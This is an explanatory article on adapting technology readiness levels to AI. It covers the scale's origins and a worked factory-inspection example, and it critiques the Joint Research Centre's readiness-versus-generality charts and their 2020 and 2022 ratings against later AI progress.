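# Adaptations of technology readiness levels to artificial intelligence systems

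## Technology readiness levels and why AI is hard to place on them

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale of how mature a technology is. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles behind the technology, to level 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in real use. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale for spacecraft technology. Defence ministries then adopted it for weapons, and the European Union now applies it to many kinds of research projects, including those in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems fit the scale poorly, and since 2017 several groups have adapted it, including the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a team of machine-learning engineers, and researchers in space, defence and medicine.

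### History and use

NASA developed the technology readiness scale because its space missions too often never used the results of its research projects on new concepts. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) recounts that NASA's managers compared successful projects with failed ones and found that the successful ones had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it on. A NASA researcher had sketched a seven-level scale in 1974, and Stanley Sadin and two colleagues published a full version in 1989. By 1991, John Mankins had added two more levels and NASA was using all nine. Early on, the required level depended on the type of component. Electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, but a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably 7.

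The US Department of Defense came to the scale through its overspending. In 1999 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, rated the technologies in a number of weapons programmes and found them anywhere from TRL 2 to TRL 9. Most of the extra cost and delay came from maturing the low ones, so the GAO advised the department to acquire nothing below TRL 7. The department has required the scale in new procurement since 2001, according to Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*. They cite a study of 62 defence programmes in which those at TRL 7 or above at the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. The rest ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%. (More ambitious programmes probably start with less mature technology and would run late anyway, so the rating need not explain the whole difference.)

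The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. In 2011 an expert group of representatives from large industries recommended it for all EU research, and from 2014 the EU's funding programme, Horizon 2020, used it to limit what projects could apply for. Projects under a call on paper-based electronics, for example, were expected to start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5. Héder complains that the EU adopted the numbers without the guidelines for assigning them. NASA and the Department of Defense had written such guidelines and brought in assessors from outside the development team. EURAXESS, the Commission's website for researchers, describes the TRL as self-declared and warns that it may differ from sector to sector. Applicants for EU funding may therefore be assigning TRLs to their own AI projects.

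### The nine levels

The EU wording below comes from *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) according to the Horizon 2020 classification*, a one-page list from the Estonian Research Council (ETAG). The grouping by test environment follows *AI Watch*, the Joint Research Centre's study of AI readiness by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022).

| TRL | EU wording | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
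| 1 | Basic principles observed | Laboratory |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Laboratory |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory |
| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Laboratory |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | Relevant |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | Relevant |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | Operational |
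| 8 | System complete and qualified | Operational |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | Operational |

An operational environment is the real setting in which the finished system has to work. A relevant environment is a test setting that simulates or approximates the real one, but sources disagree on how closely it must do so. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines it as one that reproduces the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. Under the rubric of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, conditions should be typical but need not be stressing.

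A level records what somebody has demonstrated and where, not the quality of the system. The system must perform as required in its tests, but the level does not record what the requirement was. A detector that catches 70% of defects can be at TRL 9 if its buyer required only 70%, while one that catches 99% on a laboratory bench is at TRL 4. According to GAO, a readiness assessment also does not judge whether a programme will meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance.

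Readiness is separate from adoption. Héder points out that a product at TRL 9 may be unfashionable or too expensive for its market, or a competitor may already have made it pointless. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues leave deployment costs, regulatory delay and social acceptance out of their ratings.

### A factory inspection camera on the scale

Suppose a company wants a camera above a conveyor belt to detect damaged metal brackets. Such systems usually learn only from photographs of good parts, because defective parts are scarce, and flag any part that looks different. GAO's list of evidence for software and the rubric in *AI Watch* show roughly what each level would require.

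At TRL 1 the company can rely only on published research, such as a finding that a neural network responds differently to smooth and cracked surfaces. At TRL 2 its engineers write down the application and perhaps try out parts of it on synthetic images. TRL 3 requires a working experiment in which the algorithm runs on a laboratory computer and separates good brackets from bad ones in a small but representative set of photographs. At TRL 4 a stand-alone prototype must work on a full-scale, fully representative set, still in the laboratory.

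From TRL 5 onward, stored photographs are no longer enough. At TRL 5 the engineers build a mock-up of the production line, with the factory's type of camera and lamps and real brackets moving past, and connect the detector to the software around it. At TRL 6 a near-final prototype runs on the mock-up, and the engineers should be able to explain how the mock-up differs from the factory. At TRL 7 the prototype runs in the factory, probably beside human inspectors who still make the final decisions. At TRL 8 the system is in its final form, has passed its tests across the expected range of conditions, and has any certificates that regulators require. At TRL 9 it inspects brackets every day, and the factory's records confirm that it works.

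### Why a high benchmark score does not settle the level

AI researchers mostly report progress as benchmark scores rather than readiness levels. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers that anyone can use to compare methods. The best-known one for factory inspection is MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, with defects that its makers produced in a laboratory. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen defective part than to a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for random guessing.

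The leading models exceed 99.9% on the MVTec AD benchmark. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested eight models on other data, including VAD, a set of 5,000 images from real production with more than 20 types of defect. PatchCore, an older method, had the best score on VAD, at 88.0%. GLASS and SimpleNet, two newer models that do very well on MVTec AD, scored 79.2% and 69.7%.

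Even the 88% figure overstates how useful the model would be in a factory. Baitieva and colleagues also set each model's threshold so that only 2% of bad parts would be passed as good, then counted how many good parts the model cleared. PatchCore cleared 16.5% of them and no model cleared more than 28%, so people would still have to check most of the good parts by hand. The test set-up may explain some of this shortfall, because it shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels. At twice that resolution, PatchCore's average AUROC over three data sets rose from 91.6% to 94.1%, though some of the other models got worse.

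Newer methods have not closed the gap. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, describe MVTec AD as largely saturated and turn to its successor, MVTec AD 2, which has harder objects such as transparent vials and reflective cans. Their method beat the six others in their comparison with an F1 score of 57.4%. (F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that really are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method flags. It is a stricter test than AUROC, so nobody should subtract one number from the other.)

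On the TRL scale, a benchmark result counts as a laboratory demonstration. It can support TRL 3 or 4 if the photographs represent the intended use well. Even a perfect score cannot support TRL 5, because nobody has yet tested the model connected to a camera, a belt and a reject mechanism.

### Data, drift, retraining and scope

Unlike a new conveyor motor, the bracket detector gets its behaviour from its training photographs as much as from its code. Baitieva and colleagues replaced 16% of the supposedly good training images with images of defective parts and changed nothing else. SimpleNet's average AUROC fell from 80.4% to 68.8%, and PatchCore's from 89.2% to 84.7%. Such contamination is realistic, since human inspectors can miss up to 25% of some types of defect when they sort the training images. An assessor who examined only the software would find the same program before and after the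 change. *Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) proposes a separate scale for data, on which a data set can be ready for one question but not for another.

The factory also changes after the test, which can cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists the ordinary causes in manufacturing: temperature, humidity and light vary, tools wear down, sensors degrade, and new batches of material look slightly different. These changes alter how a good part looks on camera without making it defective.

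The harm from such changes varies a great deal. When Baitieva and colleagues simulated them with noise, blur, shadows and altered colours and perspective, PatchCore's score fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and that of another model, RD4AD, fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. The simulated changes may have been harsher than real ones. On photographs of aero-engine blades taken with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, RD4AD lost less than four percentage points, although GLASS lost 17.

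The 2026 results are similarly mixed. *SPARC* (2026) cites a fall in PatchCore's score for locating defects, from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, but the second benchmark has harder objects as well as new lighting. Roming and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of lighting, because they tested their method on the same scenes under familiar and unfamiliar lighting. Its average score fell by only three points under unfamiliar lighting, from 57.4% to 54.4%, but its score on metal cans fell from an already poor 11.6% to 0.4%.

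A validated readiness level can therefore lapse even though nobody has touched the system. The scale makes little allowance for this, perhaps because it began with space, where the operating environment hardly changes. Héder gives a parallel from computer security, the function SHA-1, which computes a short fingerprint of a message so that a reader can detect tampering. It was once as proven as software gets, but by 2015 rented computing power had brought the cost of forging a message down to about $100,000, and no TRL exists for a technology that has stopped being safe. He recommends always naming the environment and the date when stating a level for information technology. The bracket detector might be rated "TRL 8 on line 3, under the lamps of March 2026". This is clumsy, but a buyer can see from it what to check. The disagreement over relevant environments matters here too, because an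 assessor who follows GAO would insist on tests in the worst light the factory has, while one who follows the milder reading could skip them.

The usual cure for drift is to retrain the model on recent photographs, and that produces a different model. NASA's guidance, as Olechowski and colleagues report it, reserves TRL 9 for an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment; the same unit in a new configuration goes back to TRL 5. Read strictly, this would mean that a factory that retrains every month hardly ever has a system at TRL 9. A looser reading lets the old rating cover every later version, including bad ones. (NASA has not settled the matter for hardware either. One of its staff told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering what a single replaced component does to the rating of a whole vehicle.)

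An inspection model can become much worse at checking earlier products as it is trained on new ones. In *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026), researchers trained models on the 15 MVTec AD categories one after another. At the end, a model called CFA scored 98.4% AUROC on zippers but 30.9% on bottles, well below chance. This case is extreme because CFA had no stored examples of earlier products to train on again. A factory that keeps its old photographs would probably avoid such a severe drop, but it would still have to retest the model to be sure.

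Finally, someone has to decide what counts as "the technology". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of driverless trains, which may be ready for an underground line or an airport shuttle but not for the general railway network. The readiness of inspection software can depend just as much on the product being inspected. Roming and colleagues used the same architecture and settings throughout, and their method scored 88.5% on fabric and 11.6% on cans.

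The bracket detector's readiness level also depends on how broadly its task is defined. Software that finds cracks in one type of bracket on one production line may be at TRL 9, while software that inspects any manufactured object for any defect, given only the engineering drawings, may be no more than a written concept, which is TRL 2. Both are "AI visual inspection", and no single level would be right for both. To address this, the Joint Research Centre kept the nine levels and added a second axis for generality, the breadth of tasks and conditions a system must cover.

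## The Joint Research Centre's charts of readiness against generality

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, rates the readiness of each AI technology several times, from a narrow version to a very broad one, and plots the ratings on a chart. It developed the method for AI Watch, a service that the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor AI in Europe. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo published the first edition of the ratings, covering 12 technologies, in 2020 and presented the method in a journal article, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021). They wrote for researchers and companies that must name a TRL in a funding proposal, and for the officials who judge whether the proposal would reach that level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues published a second edition, covering 16 technologies, in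 2022.

### The original scale, kept whole

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took their rubric, a checklist for each level, from "TRL calculators" that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had made for its own projects. They kept the number of levels and added no criteria of their own, whereas some other fields have changed the number of levels or added criteria to each one, as chemical engineers did. The rubric mentions data in places but has no entry for drift or retraining. Instead of AI-specific criteria, they offered worked examples for others to imitate.

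The authors put regulatory delay outside their scope, but the rubric they kept requires regulators' certificates for TRL 8, so the law still affects the ratings. For instance, when they rated face recognition in places such as railway stations and airports, they counted official bans as an obstacle to TRL 8.

### How a chart comes about

To choose which technologies to chart, the Joint Research Centre's researchers first divided AI into seven areas: knowledge and reasoning, learning, communication, perception, planning, robotics, and social intelligence. For the first edition they picked eleven technologies, one or two from each area, relying mainly on their own knowledge of what mattered. They added a twelfth, the virtual assistant, which combines several areas. They use "technology" loosely, for anything from a mathematical method to a finished product.

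Next they define generality levels for each technology. Each level must include the one before it, so a system at level 2 can do everything expected at level 1 and more. For the bracket detector, the levels might run from one type of bracket to any metal part from the same factory, and then to any manufactured object. A level can be broader because it covers more tasks or because it covers worse conditions, such as noisy data, and they merge the two into a single ranking. They considered treating each narrow product as a separate niche with its own TRL and counting the niches that were ready, but a field could then score well by having many very specific products that each do only one job.

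The authors then use the rubric to rate each level of generality, and plot TRL against generality. If the levels are nested, the line cannot rise as generality increases. Any system that has proved itself at level 3 has also proved itself at level 2, so the best rating at level 2 must be at least as high. The main finding of both editions, that narrow technologies reach high TRLs and broad ones do not, therefore follows in part from how the charts are built, and only the position and size of the drops depend on the evidence.

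Each rating describes the research team or company that has got furthest at that generality level. The Joint Research Centre chose this over an average because AI is digital and competitors copy it quickly. Researchers publish their papers and code openly, which offsets the slowing effect of patents, and staff who move between universities and technology companies take their knowledge with them. This argument is good for software but weaker for a driverless taxi service, because a competitor needs vehicles and permits as well as the published research.

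The best-performer rule also ignores where a system is used. The first edition extends its range for face recognition in stations and airports up to TRL 9 because the Shanghai metro was running such a system. The rating therefore shows that someone has made the technology work, but not that a European city could install it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also do not always follow the rule. In the 2022 edition, they give an "average TRL 7" to cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, although a few paragraphs earlier they put one such product, a system for traffic jams, at TRL 9.

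Finally, a panel of experts reviews the ratings. Where the panel and the authors disagree or the evidence is thin, the chart shows a vertical error bar instead of a single point.

### Two worked examples: cleaning robots and expert systems

The two editions give the same ratings for both technologies.

| Generality level | Home cleaning robots | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task without handling objects, such as vacuuming: TRL 9 | Narrow, fixed knowledge: TRL 9 |
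| 2 | One task that involves handling varied objects, such as folding laundry: TRL 3 | Narrow knowledge that is uncertain and changes: TRL 5 to 9 |
| 3 | Many household chores by the same robot: TRL 1 | Broad knowledge and common sense: TRL 1 |

People originally hoped for a cleaning robot that would lift objects and put them back, clean walls as well as floors, and work around people and pets. Manufacturers reached the market with a much more modest round machine that vacuums the floor, maps the room and avoids the stairs. The authors treat this as a common pattern, in which a technology is stuck at TRL 7 until its makers cut its scope and get a product to TRL 9.

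The Joint Research Centre rated household robots at level 2 as TRL 3, based on the most advanced examples it found, which were prototypes that folded laundry or ironed clothes. Robots that make beds or clean bathrooms were less advanced. For level 3, it found nothing to justify a rating above TRL 1. Companies were still competing at level 1, adding voice assistants and video calls to their vacuum cleaners. These features do not raise a robot's generality level, because it still cannot pick anything up.

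The cleaning levels, however, break the charts' own rule that each level contains the ones below it. Robots at level 2 are still built for a single task, and a robot that folds shirts cannot vacuum a floor. Only level 3, the general cleaner, contains the levels below it. Level 2 differs from level 1 in the difficulty of the task, which is sensible to record, rather than in breadth.

Expert systems are programs that apply rules, originally written by human specialists, to the facts of a case. At level 1 the knowledge is narrow and does not change. MYCIN and CADUCEUS, two academic systems for medical diagnosis, reached the prototype stage in the 1970s and 1980s, and the authors put them at TRL 7. (They describe these as prototypes in "relevant environments", which would justify only TRL 5 or 6 under their own rubric.) Later commercial systems, such as SID, which engineers used to design computer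 processors, reached TRL 9. The term "expert system" is less common now, but the rating still holds because many company databases run on business rules of this kind.

A level 2 system must update its own knowledge and reason under uncertainty. The researchers found such systems in medicine, industrial monitoring, stock trading and space, and they also place IBM's Watson at this level. Some were commercial products, so level 2 would seem to reach TRL 9 under the best-performer rule. The chart instead has a bar from TRL 5 to TRL 9, because many of the systems needed a lot of human maintenance and the researchers doubted that they were autonomous enough for level 2. The chart therefore presents doubt about the products' generality level as doubt about their readiness.

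Level 3 requires broad knowledge, common sense and an awareness of what the system does not know. The authors rated it TRL 1 and added that it probably belonged lower, in fundamental research, for which the scale has no level. Language programs had recently done well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to, but the authors did not count this as evidence because critics questioned whether good scores showed real progress towards common sense.

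### Steep and flat curves

The authors also interpret the shape of the line. They think a steep drop, as between levels 2 and 3 for expert systems, suggests that the next level needs fundamental research and probably new techniques. They argue that raising a benchmark score from 70% to 80% is usually a matter of time, while moving from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than incremental work. A flat line at a middling TRL suggests that the basic ideas already exist and the remaining obstacles are safety, usability or public expectations. They call flatter curves "more promising", and the second edition explains that technologies with such curves are closer to being general-purpose.

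They add that if a line is flat but never reaches TRL 9, there is no product on the market and perhaps no industry to pay for further research. Self-driving cars were an exception, because wealthy car manufacturers already existed and invested heavily. They also note that a low TRL does not always mean a long wait, because some technology companies can turn a new technique into a product in less than a year, as Google did when it put the language model BERT into its search engine.

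The authors' sorting of curves into steep and flat is hard to reconcile with their ratings. The first edition lists face recognition among the flat curves, yet its rating falls from TRL 7–9 in partly controlled settings to TRL 1–3 in uncontrolled ones. It lists text recognition among the steep curves, although the discussion places even the hardest level, which covers ancient and damaged writing, at TRL 2–6. If the authors cannot sort their own curves consistently by eye, policymakers should not put much weight on the shape.

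### What the horizontal axis measures

A deeper problem with interpreting the shapes of the charts is that no standard scale of generality exists. The authors derive the levels for each technology from its history and from what people have come to expect of it, so level 3 for cleaning robots is not equivalent to level 3 for expert systems. They suggest that one simple way to compare technologies is by the highest generality level that has reached TRL 9, but the result depends on how many levels were defined for each technology.

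They also acknowledge that splitting a level can flatten a curve. Suppose an assessor adds a new level to the cleaning chart, for a robot that picks up shoes and toys before it vacuums, and rates it TRL 6. The ratings change from 9, 3, 1 to 9, 6, 3, 1, and the largest drop shrinks from six levels to three. Readers who would have seen a need for fundamental research might now conclude that progress only needs time, although the technology is the same. The authors see some benefit in splitting levels, because a level that looks out of reach may turn out to consist of manageable steps. They consider the robot vacuum a small step of this kind, which created an industry that could pay for the next ones.

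The slopes of the lines on these charts are undefined because both axes are ordinal, which means that the numbers give an order but not a distance. TRL 6 is higher than TRL 3, but nobody has shown that the gap between them equals the gap between TRL 6 and TRL 9. The authors say in a footnote that a grid would be more accurate than a plot and that the lines joining the points may mean nothing. It is still valid to compare one technology with itself in different years, using the same levels.

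For some technologies the horizontal axis measures something other than generality. The authors took their levels for machine translation from a textbook of 1992:

1. A human translates with the help of a computer.
2. A computer translates and a human edits the text.
3. A computer translates alone, at low quality.
4. A computer translates alone, at high quality, in a restricted subject area.
5. A computer translates alone, at high quality, in any subject area.

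The authors concede that the first three levels differ mainly in autonomy, and that quality is what matters at levels 3 and 4. They kept the list because the step from level 4 to level 5 does concern generality and interested them most. But the step from level 3 to level 4 makes the task narrower. Google's translation service, their example for level 3, accepts text on any subject, whereas a system at level 4 may handle only one subject.

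Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty, since the industry's standard levels describe how much the human driver still has to do. The second edition gives the example of a lane-keeping system that counts as highly automated on a motorway in good light, needs a driver on call at night, and needs constant supervision in rain, fog or snow. A generality axis ought to show the range of conditions in which a system works, but this one shows how much the driver has to do. The authors accept that the levels simplify a problem with several dimensions, and they advise caution in interpreting the TRLs.

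### The panel and the error bars

The panel for the first edition had 16 members. Ten came from the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo works, and four from the European Commission, which employs Martínez-Plumed and Gómez. Only two did not share an employer with an author. Both editions call the panel independent, but in the second edition one of its 15 members, Carlos Monserrat, is also an author. Because of these ties, the members probably shared more assumptions with the authors than outsiders would have, but that does not make their ratings wrong, and they were specialists in at least one of the fields concerned.

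The procedure may have encouraged agreement too. The authors made an initial assessment that the panel then reviewed, and people who see a number first tend to stay near it. The Delphi method can reduce social pressure by having experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The authors did not use it, but they write that a Delphi exercise with more experts, better trained in TRLs, would make the ratings more robust and provide a systematic way to derive the error bars.

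The authors say an error bar can result from incomplete information, vague definitions of the TRLs or the generality levels, their own lack of expertise in some fields, or minor disagreements with the panel. On the expert-systems chart, the bar also covers real differences between products. A bar from TRL 5 to 9 therefore doesn't show whether the experts disagreed about one system or agreed about several different ones, and it isn't a confidence interval. The authors hoped that other groups would repeat the ratings, so that the spread of results could be used to calculate proper intervals.

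### The proposal to tie benchmarks to TRLs

The ratings rest on expert judgement, so the authors looked for numbers that might support them. They considered patent and sales figures insufficient on their own, partly because these describe the past. Benchmarks seemed more useful, and the authors sketched how different kinds might correspond to different levels. Old Atari video games, a common test for AI agents, could count as the simulated environment of TRL 5 or 6, depending on whether the test covers some components or a complete system. Tests for self-driving cars could support TRL 7. Some contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, use real cases and could support TRL 8.

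This gives benchmarks too much credit, because the Joint Research Centre's own rubric for TRL 8 also requires thoroughly debugged software, final architecture diagrams and regulators' approval. A winning contest entry has none of these, so a contest on real data could meet at most one of several conditions.

The authors also had to decide what benchmark score would be high enough to establish a readiness level. In their example, a face-recognition system scores 70%, which might be useful for some applications, but most of its errors could be on one kind of picture, such as noisy ones. The system would then have shown TRL 7 only for clear pictures and would belong at a lower generality level. They therefore suggest a much higher threshold, "e.g., 99%".

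A threshold of 99% helps only if the difficult cases are common in the test set. A system that passes can still get a tenth of the noisy pictures wrong if they make up 10% of the set, and all of them wrong if they make up 1%. Separate scores for each condition would deal with the problem more directly.

A fixed accuracy threshold also fits badly with the idea of a TRL, which depends on what the user requires. The first edition puts the simplest form of text recognition at TRL 9 and cites an accuracy of about 95% on handwritten postal addresses. That was good enough for post offices, but a 99% threshold would have excluded it. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians, 99% would be far too low.

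The authors also acknowledge that developers may fit a system to the benchmark instead of the real problem, so that it never gets from TRL 7 to TRL 9. The factory-inspection models that exceed 99.9% on MVTec AD do much worse on images from real production, which suggests that this risk is serious and that a higher threshold would not remove it. In 2020 the authors left the mapping of benchmarks to TRLs for future work, and in 2022 they repeated the proposal almost word for word.

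### The warning about funding calls

Many of the Commission's funding calls ask for a particular TRL. The authors accept this where the aim is a product that can go on sale when the project ends, but they warn that elsewhere it encourages narrow solutions. A team that must reach a high TRL may solve a simplified version of the problem, or pick a single domain that suits its techniques and add special adjustments until they work there. The project then meets its target, but the result may not carry over to any other domain. The authors are especially concerned about Future and Emerging Technologies, the part of Horizon 2020 meant for long-range research.

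They don't count projects that behaved this way, so their only support for the warning is the incentive itself, which the cleaning chart shows clearly. A team can meet a promise of TRL 9 with a slightly better vacuum cleaner, while a team working on a robot that handles household objects would do well to move from TRL 3 to TRL 4. An evaluator who looks only at TRLs would prefer the vacuum cleaner.

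The authors see a similar bias in the press and in science. AlphaGo, which beat a human master at the board game Go, attracted more attention than the later programs that extended its methods to other games and used no built-in human knowledge. The authors concede that some narrow projects generalise later, and ask only that proposals make this explicit so that evaluators can judge it.

Asking for too much generality is also risky, because a project may end up pursuing a vague notion of "artificial general intelligence" that nobody can properly evaluate. A funding call could avoid both problems by naming a generality level along with the TRL, for example by asking for a robot at TRL 5 that can tidy any living room. This would first require agreement on the levels, and the authors recommend that each research community discuss its own.

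## The Joint Research Centre's ratings of 2020 and 2022, compared with AI in 2026

The Joint Research Centre's ratings, published in 2020 and 2022, describe each technology at the time it was assessed. A rating of TRL 2 is therefore wrong if the assessors missed an earlier demonstration, but not if the technology advanced later. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also made some forecasts, most of which use phrases such as "near-term" or "short or mid-term" and name no year. One, about drones that do maintenance work, gives a range of three to five years.

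### What changed between the two editions

The second edition added four technologies to the original twelve: audio-visual content generation, massive multi-modal models, logistic robots, and robots for inspection and maintenance. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated robots that carry goods around a factory at TRL 9 if they have a space of their own, at TRL 7 to 9 if they move among people, and at TRL 5 to 8 if they must also pick up the goods. They gave inspection robots two charts, one for ground robots and one for drones, because the two markets had matured at different speeds. Remote-controlled ground robots were at TRL 9, those that inspected a site on their own were at TRL 7, and those that also made repairs were at TRL 3.

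In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave new ratings to only two of the original twelve technologies, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Facial recognition seems to have advanced more. They rated recognition in uncontrolled settings at TRL 1 to 3 in 2020 and at TRL 5 to 9 in 2022. However, part of this apparent gain comes from an easier definition. In 2020, a system in this category had to work regardless of a person's race or sex, but in 2022 that requirement became a separate category, rated at TRL 3 to 5.

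The Joint Research Centre also added a fifth level, for recognizing faces behind medical masks, which few people had asked for before March 2020. NIST, the US standards institute, tested about 200 models on border photographs with artificial masks added. The models that developers had adapted to the pandemic did better than older ones but still failed on 10% to 40% of the masked images. The Centre rated this level TRL 1 to 4.

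The other ten technologies kept their old ratings, and several kept their old text almost word for word. The method chapter of the second edition still describes each rating as that of the best performer "as per 2020". The discussion still mentions "the twelve AI technologies", and the chapter on communication introduces two technologies although it now covers three. The most recent research that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite for high-quality translation within a restricted subject is from 2006, while the new chapters cite work from 2021. Because the 2022 edition mixes material from different dates, a reader who wants a picture of AI in 2022 needs to check each chapter separately.

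### Translation and speech recognition

Machine translation had the largest gap in readiness between what was on the market and the next level of capability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated low-quality automatic translation at TRL 9, but high-quality translation in a restricted subject area (level 4) at only TRL 1 to 3, and high-quality translation of anything (level 5) at TRL 1. They called level 5 a "utopia" in the short or mid-term. Their main example was literature, because the programs of the time could not interpret a passage in context, choose between near-synonyms or handle metaphor and humour.

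The rating for level 4 was probably too low even in 2020. From the late 1970s until 2001, the Canadian government translated weather bulletins from English into French with METEO, a program built only for that purpose, and human translators corrected only a small share of its output. Level 4 covers restricted subjects, and weather bulletins are extremely restricted, so METEO should have counted as TRL 9 under the best-performer rule. The rating seems to have been based on harder material, since the report mentions business communication and complex professional texts.

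The remark about a utopia was a forecast that proved too pessimistic. A single large language model, a program that learns from huge collections of text to predict the next word, can now translate contracts, chat messages and novels. In November 2025 Amazon began offering automatic translation of whole books to authors who publish through its Kindle service, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. This is close to the example that the Joint Research Centre considered furthest away.

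The fact that a product is on sale does not prove that it is good, and level 5 has no threshold for quality. A translated novel may be accurate and still read badly, and translation is weaker in languages with little written material to learn from. An unqualified TRL 9 for level 5 would be too generous across all languages and kinds of text, but TRL 1 stopped being reasonable within a few years.

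The Joint Research Centre's forecasts for speech recognition were better. The Centre rated spoken commands and ordinary dictation at TRL 9. Level 3, rated at TRL 3 to 7, requires a system to transcribe free conversation in a restricted setting, with several speakers, distant microphones, echo and varied accents. Level 4, rated at TRL 1 to 3, requires a system to understand speech in many languages as well as native speakers do, even in bad conditions.

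Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected larger data sets and models to solve the problems of noise, accents and complicated sentences in the short or medium term. Both the forecast and the reasoning were right. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It coped well with accents and background noise. The main video-call services now transcribe meetings and label the speakers, and some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Level 3 has therefore reached the market, at least in widely spoken languages.

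Level 4 is harder to rate. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages. It gets fewer than 10% of the characters wrong in 78% of them, but it does worse in the several hundred others, and a native speaker would not be satisfied with an error rate close to 10%. The Joint Research Centre also expected that understanding emotion, pauses and a speaker's intentions would take much longer, which was probably too cautious. Since 2024 OpenAI has offered a voice assistant that processes sound directly instead of first turning it into text, so it can respond to a person's tone, although it is unclear how reliably.

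### Images, video and multi-modal models

Audio-visual generation moved fastest relative to its rating. Level 1 covers simple changes to existing material, such as sharpening a photograph or adding colour, and was rated TRL 9. Level 2 covers moving or synchronised content of one kind, such as new lip movements to match a different soundtrack. At this level, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found prototypes at TRL 5 to 7 and products at TRL 7 to 9. Level 3 requires a program to create any kind of image or sound, including combinations absent from its training data. The paper's text rates this level TRL 2 to 6, but the chart caption gives TRL 1 to 5.

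The Joint Research Centre's 2022 report said that level 3 still had "a long way to go". Its main evidence was DALL-E, OpenAI's program for drawing pictures from written descriptions, which was still a research project in 2021. OpenAI opened its successor, DALL-E 2, to everyone in September 2022. A month earlier, Stable Diffusion had been released for anyone to download and run on a home computer. The report had listed legible text among the requirements of level 3, but early products could not spell, and they also drew hands badly. By 2025 the better image generators could write a readable sign or menu, and Google's Veo 3 could produce short videos with matching speech and sound effects.

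The rating may have been fair for 2021, but the guess about distance was wrong. The paper's example of Google's quick use of BERT was a reason to doubt that guess at the time.

"Massive multi-modal models" is the authors' name for large language models and their relatives that also handle images, sound or other data. They define three levels:

1. The model learns from text and adapts to many language tasks.
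2. It handles other inputs, such as images and video, and more complex tasks and environments.
3. It reasons and has common sense, including a grasp of physics, cause and effect, and other people's minds.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues said only that level 1 had reached high TRLs. They put level 2 at TRL 3 to 5, because most of the early work dealt with colour images and a few traditional vision tasks. They put level 3 at TRL 1 to 3. They expected steady improvement in the short term and thought that progress on reasoning might follow in the longer term. This forecast was too cautious to be proved wrong, but it gave readers little idea of how fast the technology would improve.

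Commercial assistants now routinely accept photographs, speech and video, so level 2 has reached the market for work on a screen. The level was also meant to cover robots and other physical settings, where the evidence is weaker.

Reasoning came sooner than "longer term" suggests. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since moved on to open research problems. Programming assistants plan a change and carry it out across many files. The Joint Research Centre had named this kind of high-level planning as a core challenge, because language models at the time only predicted the next small step.

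They had also identified the obstacle that examples of high-level reasoning are scarce and hard to collect. Developers got round it by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which may also explain why progress has been clearest in those subjects. Level 3 also requires physical common sense and an understanding of other people, and mathematics results are not good evidence of either.

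### Learning by demonstration

A system that learns by demonstration watches somebody do a task and then does it itself. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues limited the category to tasks with simple, separate actions, such as key presses, and excluded factory work. At level 1 the system learns one domain from thousands of examples, as programs do when they learn video games. At level 2 it needs only a few examples, because its makers have built knowledge of the domain into it. For example, Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel completes a column after the user types an entry or two. Both levels were rated TRL 9.

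Level 3 requires the same system to learn from a few examples in any domain, such as a sales office or a newspaper's editorial desk. The Joint Research Centre rated it TRL 2, meaning that researchers had done little more than formulate the concept. It expected no breakthrough to TRL 9 in the near term, because the problem might depend on symbolic representations (knowledge written as explicit rules and symbols) and researchers had already worked on it for decades.

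The same volume contained evidence against this rating. Its chapter on multi-modal models describes how GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could carry out a new task after seeing very few examples. For tasks that consist of reading and writing, this is what level 3 requires, and OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. The chapter on demonstration had hardly changed since the first edition and did not mention GPT-3. The model also weakened the argument about symbols, because it had learned its background knowledge from ordinary text.

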